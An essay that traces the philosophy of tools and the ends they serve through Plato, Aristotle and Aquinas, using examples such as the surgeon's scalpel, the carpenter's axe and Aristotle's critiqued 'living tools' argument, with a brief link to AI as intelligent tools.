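Plato wants philosophers who know the good to rule. Tarrant thinks they offer "something of a solution" to the puzzle in the *Euthydemus*, since they preserve knowledge and right opinion in the city and manage all the other arts. On this account, the kingly art produces knowledge that is about something besides itself.

### Deciding when the other arts should act

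In Plato's *Statesman* (trans. Fowler, 1925), a visitor from Elea tries to separate statesmanship from the arts that most resemble it. An orator knows how to persuade a crowd, but deciding whether to persuade people, force them or leave them alone belongs to a different science. Likewise, a general knows how to fight a war, but deciding between war and peace belongs to a different science. Good judges apply the laws without giving way to bribes, fear or pity, but they get those laws from the king. The visitor concludes that the truly kingly art should rule the arts that act, rather than act itself, and should decide when they begin the most important undertakings.

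The visitor's reply contradicts the second premise, that an art benefits people only by making something good of its own. The statesman can benefit a city by choosing when other people do their work. The reply also helps with the *Charmides*, where knowledge of good and evil seemed to have no remaining use. Someone with that knowledge can still decide whether and when the doctors and shoemakers should act.

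The kingly art can do more good in the *Statesman* than in the *Euthydemus* because it acts earlier. In the *Euthydemus*, politicians receive a city after the generals have captured it. A wise politician can then treat its people kindly, but he can't undo the war. In the *Statesman*, he would have had the chance to keep the peace. For the same reason, a judge who refuses to use a confession obtained by torture does less good than someone who stops the torturer before he picks up the scalpel.

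The visitor assigns knowledge of whether and when to act to the statesman, and knowledge of how to act to the general, but these questions are hard to separate. Whether to go to war depends partly on the chances of winning, which the general may know best. Whether to cut open a man's airway depends partly on the ability of the person holding the scalpel. A statesman therefore has to listen to the experts he commands.

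The visitor also doesn't say what standard the statesman uses to pick the right time, so his account needs something like the *Republic*'s knowledge of the good. It also needs a weaker version of the third premise, because if peace and health are never good, nobody benefits when a statesman makes the right decisions about them. The account works better on Vlastos's reading, on which such things are good when a wise person has them. The kingly art could then benefit people by making sure the products of the other arts do them good.

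### Wisdom with more than one part

Fox offers another solution by dividing wisdom into ordinary productive knowledge and ethical knowledge. On this reading, no single art covers both making things and using them well, so a wise person needs several arts. Wisdom would then include ordinary crafts, which the fourth premise excludes. The reading also makes sense of the harp lessons that Socrates takes in his old age, although people in the dialogue laugh at him for it. If wisdom needs ordinary skills as well as ethical knowledge, he has a good reason to take them.

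Fox's reading explains why the search for one art that does everything had to fail. It does less to stop the regress, because we can still ask what the ethical part of wisdom is knowledge of. Nobody could learn every craft, either, but the flute-maker in the *Republic* suggests a way around this. He can make good flutes without knowing which flutes are good, as long as he listens to someone who does. Similarly, a surgeon doesn't need to know how to forge steel if she can tell the toolmaker what she needs.

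Plato's best reply combines the *Republic* with the *Statesman*. The kingly art is knowledge of the good, and whoever has it decides whether and when other people should exercise their skills. This reply is no longer circular, but Plato still has to explain what the good is.

### What the tool adds

If all the direction comes from above, it is not obvious what the tool contributes. In Plato's *Phaedo* (trans. Fowler, 1914), Socrates distinguishes a cause from whatever it needs to have its effect. He is sitting in prison, awaiting execution, because he judged it best to stay. He grants that he could not do what he thinks right without his bones and sinews, but he says it would be very careless to call them the cause. In the same way, a surgeon's scalpel is not the cause of her patient's recovery, though she could not have acted on her decision to save him without something to cut with.

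In later dialogues, Plato calls things of this second sort *sunaitia*, or contributory causes. According to *Plato on Sunaitia* (Campbell 2023), the word ordinarily meant an accomplice, such as someone who gives a killer his weapon. Plato instead treated the weapon as the accomplice and the user's mind as the true cause.

The *Timaeus*, Plato's account of how a divine craftsman made the world, applies the idea to nature. The craftsman uses physical things as servants to make the world as good as possible. Plato argues that these things cannot be the real causes because they have no understanding, which only a soul can have. Most people take them for the real causes because they heat, cool, harden and melt other things. Fingernails, for example, are made of sinew, skin and bone, but their true cause is the gods' thought that the animals they planned to create later would need claws and hoofs.

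In the *Statesman*, people who make tools for weaving claim a share in the weaver's work, and the visitor agrees that they have one. In Benjamin Jowett's translation (in *The Complete Plato*), the visitor calls the arts that make spindles and combs "co-operative" and the arts that make the clothes "causal".

The description in the *Phaedo* is too strict for most tools, because a surgeon with spare scalpels did not need the particular one she used. Campbell argues that Plato later cared less about whether a thing was necessary than about whether someone used it. On this view, a contributory cause is anything a soul sets in motion and uses for its own end, so a replaceable scalpel still counts as one.

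Campbell also says that contributory causes have no causal power of their own. That seems too strong, and some of his own evidence counts against it. In the *Laws*, the soul "takes over" movements that bodies already have and guides them. Campbell also cites a comparison by Plutarch, a later follower of Plato, with a musician who makes sound tuneful but does not create it. Similarly, a surgeon uses the hardness of steel but does not create it. The *Timaeus* says that contributory causes without wisdom have accidental and disorderly effects, but these are still effects. The sword that cured the tyrant by cutting open his tumour had such an effect. So a tool adds a power to change things, and its user directs that power to an end.

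A beginner also gets some benefit from the experience behind a well-made tool, even though the tool itself understands nothing. The carpenter shaped the shuttle for weaving, and weavers had told him which shapes worked. But their advice was about how to weave well, so it doesn't help the beginner judge whether the cloth is worth making.

A tool can be a contributory cause without serving a good end. A scalpel contributes to a torturer's work in the same way as it does to a surgeon's. According to the *Laws*, a soul that uses bodies with understanding guides them well, and a soul that lacks understanding guides them badly.

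It is less clear what Plato should say about people who carry out someone else's plans. Campbell counts hammers, bricks, walls and the craft of building among the contributory causes of statesmanship, and thinks builders may belong there too. But Plato denied that bone and sinew are true causes on the grounds that they lack understanding, which builders have. A statesman who sends a general to war is also using someone who can understand the order and refuse it.

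## Aristotle on ranked ends, living tools and practical wisdom

Aristotle studied with Plato for about twenty years and agreed with him that some arts direct others. But he doubted that knowing Plato's Form of the good would help anyone weave or heal. He also explained how a craftsman's knowledge gets into the movement of a tool, and he called slaves "living tools" in a defence of slavery.

### From the bridle to the city

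Aristotle begins the *Nicomachean Ethics* (trans. W. D. Ross) by claiming that every art and action aims at some good. Medicine aims at health and strategy at victory. Some of these ends serve others. Bridle-makers make bridles for riders, and cavalrymen ride to help a general win. Aristotle calls the art that directs another a "master art" and ranks its end above the other's because people pursue the lower end for the sake of the higher.

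Aristotle puts politics at the top because it settles which sciences a city should have, who should learn them and how far. It also uses strategy and rhetoric, and sets laws about what everyone must do and avoid. Its end therefore includes the ends of all the other sciences, and he identifies that end with the human good, which is happiness. By happiness he means a whole life of acting well, rather than a feeling.

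A bridle can serve this end through a chain of users. It lets riders turn their horses, so they can carry out a general's orders. The general's victory keeps the city safe, so its people can live well. But each step must lead to the next. If the war ruins the general's own city, the bridle contributes just as much to his victory, but the victory does the city no good.

Aristotle argues that people must want something for its own sake, because if they wanted each thing only for the sake of the next, their desire would be "empty and vain". This shows at most that every chain of ends stops somewhere, not that they all stop at the same place. A man may ride to war for his city and ride on a free afternoon because he enjoys it. Aristotle allows for this, saying that if there are several final ends, the good will be the most final of them. A better reason for putting politics at the top is that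 even if a city has several final ends, pursuing them will sometimes require the same horses, and someone has to decide between them.

Aristotle says that people who know the chief good are more likely to achieve it, like archers who have a target to aim at. But a bridle-maker can aim at what riders need and leave the higher ends to others. A statesman's judgement of the end can govern the use of a tool he never touches. If he decides against a war and his general obeys, the bridles are not used in battle, even if their maker never thought about the war.

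This works only while everyone in between obeys. If the general loves war more than he loves the city, he may march anyway, and a bridle-maker who thinks only about what riders want will go on supplying him. A bridle-maker with some idea of what the city needs could refuse. So not everyone in the chain has to know the highest end, but the chain fails easily if only one person does.

### The helmsman and the maker of the rudder

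Plato thought the user of a tool has knowledge and the maker only right belief. In the *Physics*, Aristotle says both have knowledge, but of different things. A helmsman knows what form a rudder should have and tells the maker, who knows which wood to use and how to work it. The user's art directs the maker's because the user knows the form.

This improves on Plato's view, which had trouble with defects that users cannot see. On Aristotle's view, the maker and the helmsman can advise each other, though neither learns from the rudder where the ship should go. For example, a maker who knows that no wood will survive in a rudder as thin as the helmsman wants has good reason to correct him.

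Some scholars think that in Aristotle's theory a tool has its own end. The book chapter *The relation between matter and form in artefacts* holds that artefacts in the *Physics* have intrinsic ends, as natural things do. For example, a full definition of a house would mention that it shelters people from wind, heat and storms. In this sense steering is the rudder's own end, since nobody could explain what a rudder is without mentioning steering. But the rudder can have this kind of end without wanting or choosing anything.

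Lauzon (2023) argues that Aristotle recognised cases between a thing's fulfilling its own nature and someone else's arbitrary use of it. A rudder in a helmsman's hands seems to be such a case. The helmsman moves it from outside, but he uses it to steer, which is what it is for, whereas using it as a weapon would be arbitrary.

### How the craftsman's knowledge reaches the material

Aristotle's most detailed account of how tools work comes from his biology. In *On the Generation of Animals*, he wanted to explain how a male animal could help form its offspring if, as he believed, it contributed no material to it. He explained this by comparison with a carpenter. Both parents do contribute material, so his theory of reproduction is wrong, but the comparison does not depend on the biology.

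Aristotle says that when a carpenter makes a bed, the form of the bed is in his soul. His soul and his knowledge of carpentry move his hands, which move his tools, which move the wood. This movement varies with what he is making and gives the wood its shape, but no part of him ends up in the wood.

In another example, Aristotle says that heat and cold can soften or harden iron but cannot make a sword. The movement of the smith's tools makes the sword, because this movement contains "the principle of the art".

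Whether a smith makes a sword or a ploughshare depends on the order, direction and force of his hammer blows, which depend on what he knows and what he intends to make. The heat doesn't determine which he makes, because iron softens at the same temperature for both. A hammer that fell off a shelf might hit the iron just as hard as he does, but it would only leave a dent.

The smith's knowledge gives the hammer's movement its pattern, much as a writer's knowledge of spelling guides the movement of her pen. The movement contains the art only in this sense, since the hammer itself has no knowledge of swords. The hammer contributes its weight and hardness, without which the smith could make the right movements and still produce nothing. Aquinas later based a theory of an instrument's two actions on examples like this.

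The form in the smith's soul is that of a sword, not of a just war. He could make exactly the same movements whether he was arming a city's defenders or pirates. A surgeon and a murderer might cut the first few millimetres of a throat in the same way. The surgeon's good end affects how her scalpel moves only where a worse end would require a different movement, as when she stops at the airway. Otherwise it affects only whether she cuts at all. Aristotle's account therefore explains how a craft shapes a tool's movement much better than how a moral end does.

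Aristotle also mentions automatic machines, which people in his time showed as curiosities. Someone sets the first part moving, and each part then moves the next, so the person moves the later parts without touching them. A user can therefore direct a tool after letting go of it. But if she changes her mind about the end, the machine keeps running unless she can stop it. Frankfurt's driver, coasting downhill, is in a better position because he can brake.

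### What a weaver would gain from knowing the good

Before giving his own view of the good, Aristotle criticizes Plato's. He argues that "good" has too many senses to name a single thing, since what makes honour good differs from what makes wisdom or pleasure good. If there were one Form of the good, there would be one science of it. But even the right moment to act has no single science, because generals study it in war and doctors study it in disease. And if the Form did exist apart from everything else, no one could achieve it, while the purpose of ethics is to find a good that people can achieve.

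Aristotle then considers the reply that the Form may be useful as a pattern, because people who know it will be better at recognising the goods within their reach. He finds this somewhat plausible but has two answers to it.

The first is that experts in every science do without the Form. If it were so great a help, they would surely have looked for it. This is weak evidence, because experts can overlook useful things for a long time. Surgeons operated for centuries before they routinely disinfected their hands.

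Aristotle's second answer is that it is hard to see how knowing the good itself would help a weaver or a carpenter in his own craft, or make anyone a better doctor or general. A doctor, he says, studies human health, or really the health of the particular person she is treating, rather than health in general.

A Platonist can accept what Aristotle says about the weaver. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates had already granted that shoemakers would still make shoes in a city without knowledge of good and evil. Such knowledge matters to whoever decides how much of the city's wool to make into cloaks and how much to trade for grain. Aristotle can hardly object, because he has just assigned that decision to politics and said that knowing the chief good makes a great difference to life.

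The doctor is a better example for the Platonist than for Aristotle. A surgeon whose dying patient has refused treatment may know everything about his health and still not know whether to operate, because she also needs to know something about what is good besides health. But the Platonist has to explain how she would get from the Form of the good to a decision about this patient, and Plato never does. Both sides can agree that someone has to know what is worth doing, but they disagree about whether this is knowledge of one supreme object or an ability to judge particular cases.

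### Practical wisdom and cleverness

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from craft by distinguishing acting from making. Making aims at a product beyond the activity, as building aims at a house, whereas acting well is its own end. Craft is the ability to make things with true reasoning, and practical wisdom is the ability to act with true reasoning about what is good and bad for human beings. People with practical wisdom, such as Pericles in Aristotle's example, deliberate well about the good life as a whole, not just about health or strength.

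One movement of a scalpel can be both production and action. The surgeon makes an opening in the airway, and in doing so treats a patient well or badly. Aristotle says that practical thought rules productive thought, because everyone who makes something makes it for some further end.

Aristotle also gives a test for telling craft from practical wisdom. In a craft, a person who makes a mistake on purpose is better than one who cannot help it, but in practical wisdom, as in the virtues, he is worse. A pianist who plays a wrong note as a joke has lost none of her skill, but someone who is cruel on purpose can't defend his wisdom in the same way.

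Practical wisdom also requires knowledge of particulars. Aristotle imagines a man who knows that light meat is easy to digest but does not know which meats are light. He will not make anyone healthy, but a man who knows that chicken is wholesome probably will. This is why experienced people often do better than people who know the theory, and why young people can be good at mathematics but rarely have practical wisdom.

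This is a fair warning to a Platonist, whose knowledge of the good itself might turn out to be like knowing about light meat. But the man who knows only about chicken will not know what to serve when there is none. Aristotle thinks it best to have both kinds of knowledge, but prefers knowledge of particulars if we can have only one.

Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to reach whatever target one has set. Cleverness deserves praise when the target is noble but is "mere smartness" when the target is bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and good character. All reasoning about what to do starts from some view of what is best, and Aristotle says that wickedness distorts this view, so a bad person cannot be practically wise.

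The torturer who believes in his cause is clever in this sense, because he works out how to get a confession and gets one. Aristotle says such a person has deliberated correctly in a way, but has got himself a great evil. The torturer who knows his work is vile is more like the people Aristotle calls incontinent, who follow their passions and so gain nothing from what they know.

The kind passer-by with the scalpel has what Aristotle calls natural virtue, a good disposition that reason does not yet guide. Aristotle compares it to a strong body without sight, which falls harder because it is strong. The passer-by also lacks surgical skill. Practical wisdom would not give him that skill, but it might have made him notice that he lacked it and look for a doctor before he started cutting.

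Aristotle says that nobody can be fully good without practical wisdom or practically wise without being good, so each seems to require the other first. His answer is upbringing. Adults train children's natural dispositions, and someone raised in good habits already has the right starting points or can easily get them. Character and judgement can then develop together.

That explains how people become wise, but not how they can tell whether they are. A torturer brought up under a regime that honours torturers also has starting points, and they seem just as obvious to him. Aristotle would say that vice has blinded him, and the torturer could say the same about Aristotle. To settle the dispute, they would have to argue about what a good human life is. Aristotle argues that human beings live well by using reason well, but he calls his account an outline, and a clever torturer could claim to reason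 very well.

Aristotle himself raises another objection, that people need not acquire practical wisdom if they can obey someone who has it, just as patients follow their doctors' advice without studying medicine. He replies that a person can do everything a good man would do and still not be good, since a good person chooses right actions for their own sake. This reply is about the user and gives no reason to think the tool will do worse. A trainee who operates because a wise senior surgeon told him to may save the patient just as surely as the surgeon would have.

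It is also unclear whether knowledge sets the end. Aristotle says that virtue makes people aim at the right target and practical wisdom makes them take the right means, but he also says that practical wisdom truly grasps the end. If virtue sets the end, using a tool well depends on what its user wants as well as what she knows.

### Misusing knowledge

Aristotle argues for this directly in Book 8 of the *Eudemian Ethics* (trans. Rackham, 1981), where he asks whether people can misuse knowledge. He starts with eyes. A person can use an eye to see normally, or misuse its power of sight by squinting on purpose to see double. Someone who sold or ate an eye would not be using it as an eye.

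People can misuse knowledge in the same way. Someone who knows how to spell a word can misspell it on purpose, and Aristotle says that she is then using knowledge as ignorance. He turns this into an argument against Socrates, who thought that the virtues were forms of knowledge:

1. A person can use any form of knowledge to make the mistakes that an ignorant person makes.
2. So if justice were a form of knowledge, a person could use justice to act unjustly.
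3. Nobody can act unjustly out of justice.
4. So justice is not a form of knowledge.

If wisdom is only knowledge, it should also be possible "to act foolishly on the basis of wisdom", in the words of a 2012 translation of the *Eudemian Ethics*. When someone misuses an ordinary kind of knowledge, a higher kind directs the misuse. A teacher might misspell a word to test her pupils because she knows how to teach as well as how to spell. But wisdom is supposed to be the highest knowledge, so no other knowledge could direct its misuse.

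The remaining possibility is desire, since a strong appetite can lead a person to act against his reason. But Aristotle thinks that if bad desires could turn wisdom into foolish action, good desires could turn folly into wise action, which he finds absurd. He concludes that people are wise and good at the same time. In his view, Socrates was right that nothing is mightier than wisdom, but wrong to suppose that wisdom is scientific knowledge. Aristotle considers wisdom a form of goodness and "another kind of cognition".

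Socrates could deny that the first premise holds for knowledge of the good. The teacher misspells a word because she wants something more than correct spelling, but a person who knows what is best has nothing better to want. This reply works only if people always want most what they know to be best, which is a claim about desire. So even on Socrates' view, right use depends on both knowing the good and wanting it, though he thinks that knowing the good always makes a person want it.

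Aristotle counts nobody as wise who is not also good, so wisdom by his definition cannot be misused. A clever person with the same information could still do terrible things, but he would not count as wise. Even if this is a trick of definition, it has a practical consequence. A medical school that wants its graduates to use their scalpels well has to shape what its students want, or choose students who already want the right things.

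Knowledge is not always necessary either. Aristotle describes lucky people who reason badly, or not at all, but succeed because they want the right thing at the right time. He compares them to people who sing well without lessons and could not teach others. The lucky are like the man in Plato who has a true belief about the road to Larissa, though desire rather than belief guides them.

Aristotle's view of wealth, power and health is close to that of the *Euthydemus*. He says they do not benefit people who are foolish, unjust or dissolute, just as a healthy man's diet does not benefit an invalid. Unlike Socrates, he still calls them good by nature, in the way that the diet is a good one even though it is bad for the invalid.

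### The look-out and the slave

Aristotle says in the *Politics* (trans. Jowett) that some tools are lifeless and others are living. For a ship's pilot, the rudder is a lifeless tool and the look-out is a living one. A household also needs tools, and he calls a slave a living possession and a tool that takes precedence over all the others.

He then imagines tools that work by themselves, like the walking statues of Daedalus. If a shuttle could weave and a plectrum play the lyre without a hand to guide them, Aristotle says, master craftsmen would not need servants and masters would not need slaves. He adds that a shuttle is for production, because it makes cloth, while a slave, like a bed or a garment, is for action, because he helps his master to live.

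This explains why masters want slaves, but not whether owning them is just. Aristotle knew that some people thought slavery unjust because it rested on force and had no basis in nature. He answers that some people are slaves by nature. In his view, they can follow other people's reasoning but cannot reason for themselves, so they are better off with a master.

Aristotle's own evidence counts against this. He says that slaves have no ability to deliberate at all, but also that rich masters have stewards manage their slaves so that the masters can do philosophy or politics. These stewards were often slaves, and nobody can manage a household without deliberating. He also criticises people who say that masters should only give slaves orders, because he thinks slaves need admonition even more than children do, and nobody admonishes a tool such as a rudder. Although he says that nature intends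 to give slaves and free people different bodies, he admits that the opposite often happens.

The self-moving shuttle is also a problem for Aristotle's claim that slavery is good for the slave. If the claim were true, a slave would need a master just as much after looms became automatic. But Aristotle says that masters would have no need of slaves in a world of such tools, and he does not ask what the slaves would then do for masters. This suggests that slavery served the masters' needs rather than the slaves'.

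Aristotle's account of the carpenter explains why the comparison fails. A carpenter's soul moves his hands, and his hands move the saw, so the form of the bed passes from him to the wood. A master who wants a cloak cannot move a slave this way. He gives an order, and the slave works out how to carry it out. The form of the cloak is now in the slave's soul, which moves the slave's hands, so the slave is the craftsman by Aristotle's own account of craft. Aristotle himself says that the master need only know how to order what the slave must know how to do.

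Unlike the rudder, the look-out has to judge that a rock is dangerous and decide to shout. He has his own reason to shout, since he will drown if the ship sinks, but he could also keep quiet because he hates the captain. The pilot's judgement of the end settles what the rudder does, but it settles what the look-out does only if the look-out goes along with it. The look-out also cares where the ship is going, so the pilot may owe him an explanation, which nobody owes a rudder.

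In a passage on friendship in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls a slave "a living tool" and a tool "a lifeless slave". He says that a master cannot be friends with a slave as a slave, but can be friends with him as a man, because there is some justice between any two people who can share in a system of law or make an agreement.

The distinction between a person and his role makes sense for the look-out. The captain can use him during his watch and drink with him as a friend afterwards. But the *Politics* defines a slave as someone who belongs wholly to his master, so he is never outside his role. If a slave can make agreements, he can be wronged by an arrangement he never agreed to, and calling him a tool does not change that.

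Ober and Tasioulas (2024), in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, call Aristotle's defence of natural slavery a "doomed attempt" and take it as a warning against treating beings with intellects comparable to ours as instruments. They want people to build AI systems as "intelligent tools" that help humans flourish, rather than as a race of artificial beings with human-like moral standing. On this view, a shuttle that wove by itself could still be a tool, because it could move itself without having ends of its own, which the look-out has even when standing still.

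## Aquinas on how an instrument shares in an end beyond its own power

Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century Dominican friar, built a general theory of instruments from Aristotle's idea that a craftsman's movement passes through his tools. Christians believed that baptism, in which someone washes a person with water while saying certain words, helps to free that person from sin. Aquinas needed the theory to explain how water could do this.

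A sacrament, such as baptism, is a sacred rite that Christians believe gives people grace, a gift from God that heals the effects of sin and lets a person share in God's own life. The minister of a sacrament is whoever performs it, usually a priest. Aquinas explained sacraments by comparing them with a carpenter's axe, so readers who do not believe in grace can still judge his account of tools. Davison now applies Aquinas's theory to machine learning.

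### The axe and the couch

Aquinas distinguishes principal causes from instrumental causes in the *Summa Theologiae* (New Advent, *Question 62. The sacraments' principal effect, which is grace*). A principal cause acts by its own power, and its effect resembles it, as when fire makes other things hot. An instrumental cause acts only because a principal cause moves it, and the effect resembles the principal cause instead. A couch made with an axe resembles the plan in the carpenter's mind, not the axe. The resemblance must be to what the user has in mind, since a doctor who is ill can still make a patient well.

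According to Aquinas, an axe has two actions. Its proper action is cutting, which it does because it is sharp. Its instrumental action is making a couch, which it does only because someone who knows how to make couches is moving it. The axe makes the couch by cutting, not in a separate step afterwards. Similarly, Aquinas thinks that the water in baptism cleanses the soul by washing the body, because God is using it.

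Describing the axe as having two actions makes it easy to see why a carpenter cannot make a couch with a feather, and why an axe left on a bench makes nothing, even if it might be simpler to say that the axe has one movement with two results, cut wood and a couch.

The theory gives three conditions for a thing to be an instrument of some effect:

1. An agent moves the tool in order to produce the effect.
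2. The tool does work of its own.
3. Through that work, the tool helps to produce something that it could not produce by itself.

A scalpel meets all three conditions when a surgeon uses it to open a choking man's airway. A scalpel that slides off a tray and cuts a nurse's foot fails the first. A lucky charm that the surgeon always carries when she operates fails the second, unless it steadies her nerves. The passer-by's scalpel fails the third if he cuts in the wrong place, because the cut does not help the man breathe.

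The sword that cured a tyrant by opening his tumour is a harder case. An assassin moved it, and its cut produced health, which no sword could produce alone. But the assassin meant to kill, so the sword fails the first condition. On this theory, a tool shares in an end only if it contributes to that end and someone directs it to that end.

Frost, in *What is Instrumental Causation?*, stresses that Aquinas's instruments have powers of their own and don't only transmit someone else's. A builder picks a saw rather than a hammer because the saw's own powers suit the job. Frost also points out that a principal cause can move its instrument without pushing it, as when a king gives a servant an order or a rider shows a horse a carrot. So Aquinas counts some beings with minds as instruments, and he has to explain how they differ from other instruments.

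Instruments can also work in series or in groups. Aquinas calls a hand a "united" instrument because it is part of the agent, and a stick a "separate" one, which the hand moves. In baptism, the water and the words form one sacrament, and he says a single power works through both. Similarly, a surgeon uses a scalpel, clamp and breathing tube under one plan to restore a man's breathing, which none of them does alone.

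### The power that passes through a tool

An axe cannot make a couch by itself, but Aquinas says it receives an "instrumental power" when a carpenter uses it. This power is incomplete and passes from one thing to another, as motion does. The axe has it only while the carpenter is moving it, though it stays sharp afterward.

Aquinas compares this to speech. A voice is only a physical sound, but it can put a thought into a listener's mind because it comes from a thought in the speaker's. He says that a physical thing can, in the same way, have a spiritual power for a moment without having it permanently. Sacraments "contain" grace in this sense, not as a jar contains ointment. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because turning sounds into thoughts depends a good deal on the listener, and someone who does not know the language hears the same sounds without understanding them.

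Later theologians disagreed about what this passing power was. McShane (2022), in *On the Causality of the Sacraments*, quotes Cajetan, a sixteenth-century commentator on Aquinas, who called it a spiritual force and identified it with grace in an incomplete form. To counter Cajetan, McShane cites Louis Billot, a later Jesuit theologian, who asked what such a force might be.

John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan who taught a generation after Aquinas, had a more basic objection. According to an essay from the Theopolis Institute, he agreed with Aquinas that instruments get their causal powers from the motion of the principal agent, but he thought it contradictory for a material thing to have a supernatural power, so that not even God could give one to water. Solère (2019), in *Duns Scotus versus Thomas Aquinas on Instrumental Causality*, adds that Aquinas posits many layers of causation and does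 not sharply distinguish artificial from natural instruments, whereas Scotus separates the two and explains each more simply. Moser (2025), in *Toward a More Precise Thomistic Account of the Instrument Doctrine*, considers five answers to the Scotist objection and argues that only one succeeds.

On Aristotle's account of the smith's hammer, the passing power of an ordinary tool such as an axe can be the pattern of its movement, and nothing else has to enter the axe. Baptism is much harder to explain, because nobody can trace the steps from wet skin to a clean soul as they can trace the steps from an axe's cuts to a couch. Aquinas's claim that body and soul make up one thing does not explain how washing one would cleanse the other.

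A moral end does not raise the same difficulty as grace, because a tool needs no moral power to share in it. The tool only needs to play a physical part in a result that is good. When a surgeon uses a scalpel to open a man's airway, and there is moral reason to save him, the surgeon has achieved a moral end once the man is breathing. The goodness of saving his life is not an extra effect that the scalpel must then produce.

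### How much of the effect comes from the tool

Suppose I move a stone with a stick. *Agir en vertu d'un autre* (2022), a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of a French book on Aquinas and instruments, uses this case to show why Aquinas needed a theory of instruments. If the stick causes the stone to move, it seems to do more than a stick can do. But if the stick contributes nothing, I am the only cause, which also seems wrong.

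Aquinas's solution, in the *Summa contra Gentiles*, is that the whole effect comes from both causes, each in its own way. He is discussing how God and natural things can cause the same event, and he compares them to a craftsman and his tool. A carpenter and his axe each produce the whole of every cut, unlike two men carrying a table, who each bear part of the weight.

It therefore makes little sense to ask what percentage of a patient's survival came from the scalpel. A better surgeon does not reduce the scalpel's contribution. But "whole" covers only the work that the carpenter does with the axe. He may also glue the joints and stuff the cushions, and the axe has no part in that.

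The principal agent and the instrument are both causes, but Aquinas says elsewhere in the *Summa Theologiae* that the action belongs to the principal agent, so we say that the builder built the house, not that his tools did. Frost thinks it reasonable to say that the saw built the house too. These remarks are compatible if Frost means that the saw is one of the causes of the house and Aquinas means that the builder did the building. Calling the saw a cause in this sense still leaves the builder responsible for any faults in the house.

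### The arrow and the archer

Aquinas's most famous example of an instrument is the arrow in his fifth argument for the existence of God. He says that things without knowledge cannot head for an end unless someone with knowledge directs them, as an archer directs an arrow. He returns to the example when he discusses human action, arguing that beings with reason move themselves towards an end, but things without reason need something else to move them or give them an inclination towards it.

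An arrow heads for a target without wanting to hit it. Aquinas's argument for God depends on treating all of nature the same way. People who think that natural selection explains why roots grow towards water will reject that, but they can still accept what he says about arrows. In the part of the *Summa* on ministers, in New Advent's translation, Aquinas says that a lifeless instrument has no intention of its own and has instead the motion that the principal agent gives it.

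This motion can stand in for an intention only as far as the user is skilled. A clumsy archer may intend to hit a target but send the arrow towards a cow. The passer-by, who does not know where to cut, has the same problem. To make a tool tend towards a good end, a user needs enough skill to give it a motion that leads there.

Even an expert can do this only with the nearer ends. A smith's hammer blows, for example, are the same whether he is arming defenders or pirates. An arrow can also tend towards the safety of a city, but only because of what the archer intends and how the shot fits into the rest of the battle.

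### Use belongs to the will

In New Advent's *Question 16. Use, which is an act of the will*, Aquinas says that to use a thing is to apply it to an activity, as people apply a stick to striking. Strictly speaking, using something is an act of the will, which is the power to want and choose what reason presents as good. This is because the will first sets the other powers moving, while reason directs them and the hands and other parts of the body do the work.

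The will uses knowledge as well as physical tools such as sticks. In *The Distinctions Among the Intellectual Virtues*, an English version of another part of the *Summa*, Aquinas says that having knowledge does not incline a person to use it; the will must move him to do so. This conflicts with Socrates' view that anyone who knows what is good will act on it, and it better explains the torturer who knows that his work is vile but does it anyway.

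Using something also takes reason, because the user has to see one thing as a way of getting another. Aquinas thinks animals cannot do this. An animal strikes with its horns by instinct, without knowing how horns are related to striking, so it does not use them in his sense. He may have been wrong about some animals, since chimpanzees fish for termites with twigs they have stripped of leaves. People meet this requirement easily, and a torturer who sees a scalpel as a way to get a confession meets it too.

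Aquinas thinks that use can come either before or after choice. Before a surgeon chooses to operate, she considers how an operation would serve her end, and in a sense she is already using the means in thought. After she has chosen, her will moves her hand. Knowledge of the good can matter at both points, since she may decide against operating, or stop partway through because a nurse tells her that the patient had refused. A user who thinks about the end only before she starts has no reason to stop partway.

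Craft makes less difference to whether someone uses a tool for good. Aquinas defines it as right reasoning about things to be made, and says that it gives a person the ability to do good work but does not make him use that ability well. We praise a craftsman, as a craftsman, for the quality of what he makes and not for his motives. Similarly, a geometer's anger does not make his proof any worse. A craftsman who makes something badly on purpose is acting against his craft, so the bad work does not show a fault in the craft.

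To use a craft well, a person also needs a good will, which Aquinas thinks comes from moral virtues such as justice. Justice, in his example, inclines a craftsman to do his work reliably. A builder may know how to mix sound mortar and still water it down to save money, because he does not care about the people who will live in the house. But Aquinas adds that a good will is not enough without the craft.

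Prudence, Aquinas's name for practical wisdom, gives people the ability to act well and makes them use it well. Like Aristotle, he thinks that nobody can have it without wanting the right ends. Decisions start from these ends as proofs start from first principles. But he allows that someone who deliberates well about war or sailing is a prudent general or captain, though not prudent without qualification. Likewise, the torturer who believes in his cause may be prudent about interrogations but about little else.

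### The leaden coin

Some theologians of Aquinas's time thought that sacraments needed no power of their own. If a king decrees that anyone who presents a certain leaden coin will receive a hundred pounds, the coin does nothing to produce the money. The owner receives it only because the king has decided to pay. On this view, God has likewise promised grace to everyone who receives the sacraments properly, and he gives it to them directly. The water of baptism wets the body but does not help produce grace.

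Courtenay (2016), in *The King and the Leaden Coin*, calls this "covenantal causality" because it depends on a pact between God and human beings. Medieval writers called the coin a cause *sine qua non* (Latin for "without which not"). They may have taken the example from life, since churches and charities of the time gave the poor tokens to exchange for alms.

Courtenay finds versions of the view in several thirteenth-century writers. Richard Fishacre compared sacraments to tin tokens that a king's servant gives to the poor to admit them to the king's dinner. Robert Kilwardby, who considered the view more plausible than its rival, reported the example of a king's letter that frees a prisoner because of what it signifies, though it cannot untie him or pull him out of his cell. Bonaventure was undecided at first and later supported the view more firmly. Some historians trace the view to Bernard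 of Clairvaux or William of Auvergne, but Courtenay doubts this, because Bernard never mentions a pact and William's remarks are too short and vague.

Aquinas rejected the coin model in 1255 and again in the *Summa*. He first argued that if the coin does nothing to bring about the payment or prepare for it, it is a cause only by accident. When a white man builds a house, we can say that something white built it, but his colour did not help. In the *Summa*, he argues that the coin is just a sign of the king's order. If sacraments worked this way, they would only be signs of grace, much as a ring is a sign that someone has become a bishop. But many saints taught that sacraments also cause grace.

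These arguments show what the coin model implies, but they refute it only for people who accept the saints' authority and take their words literally. Fishacre thought the saints may have been using the word "cause" loosely. His example was Naaman, a leper in the Bible who recovers after a prophet tells him to wash in the Jordan. People may say that the water healed him, but Fishacre held that, strictly speaking, God healed him and the water was only something without which God did not act.

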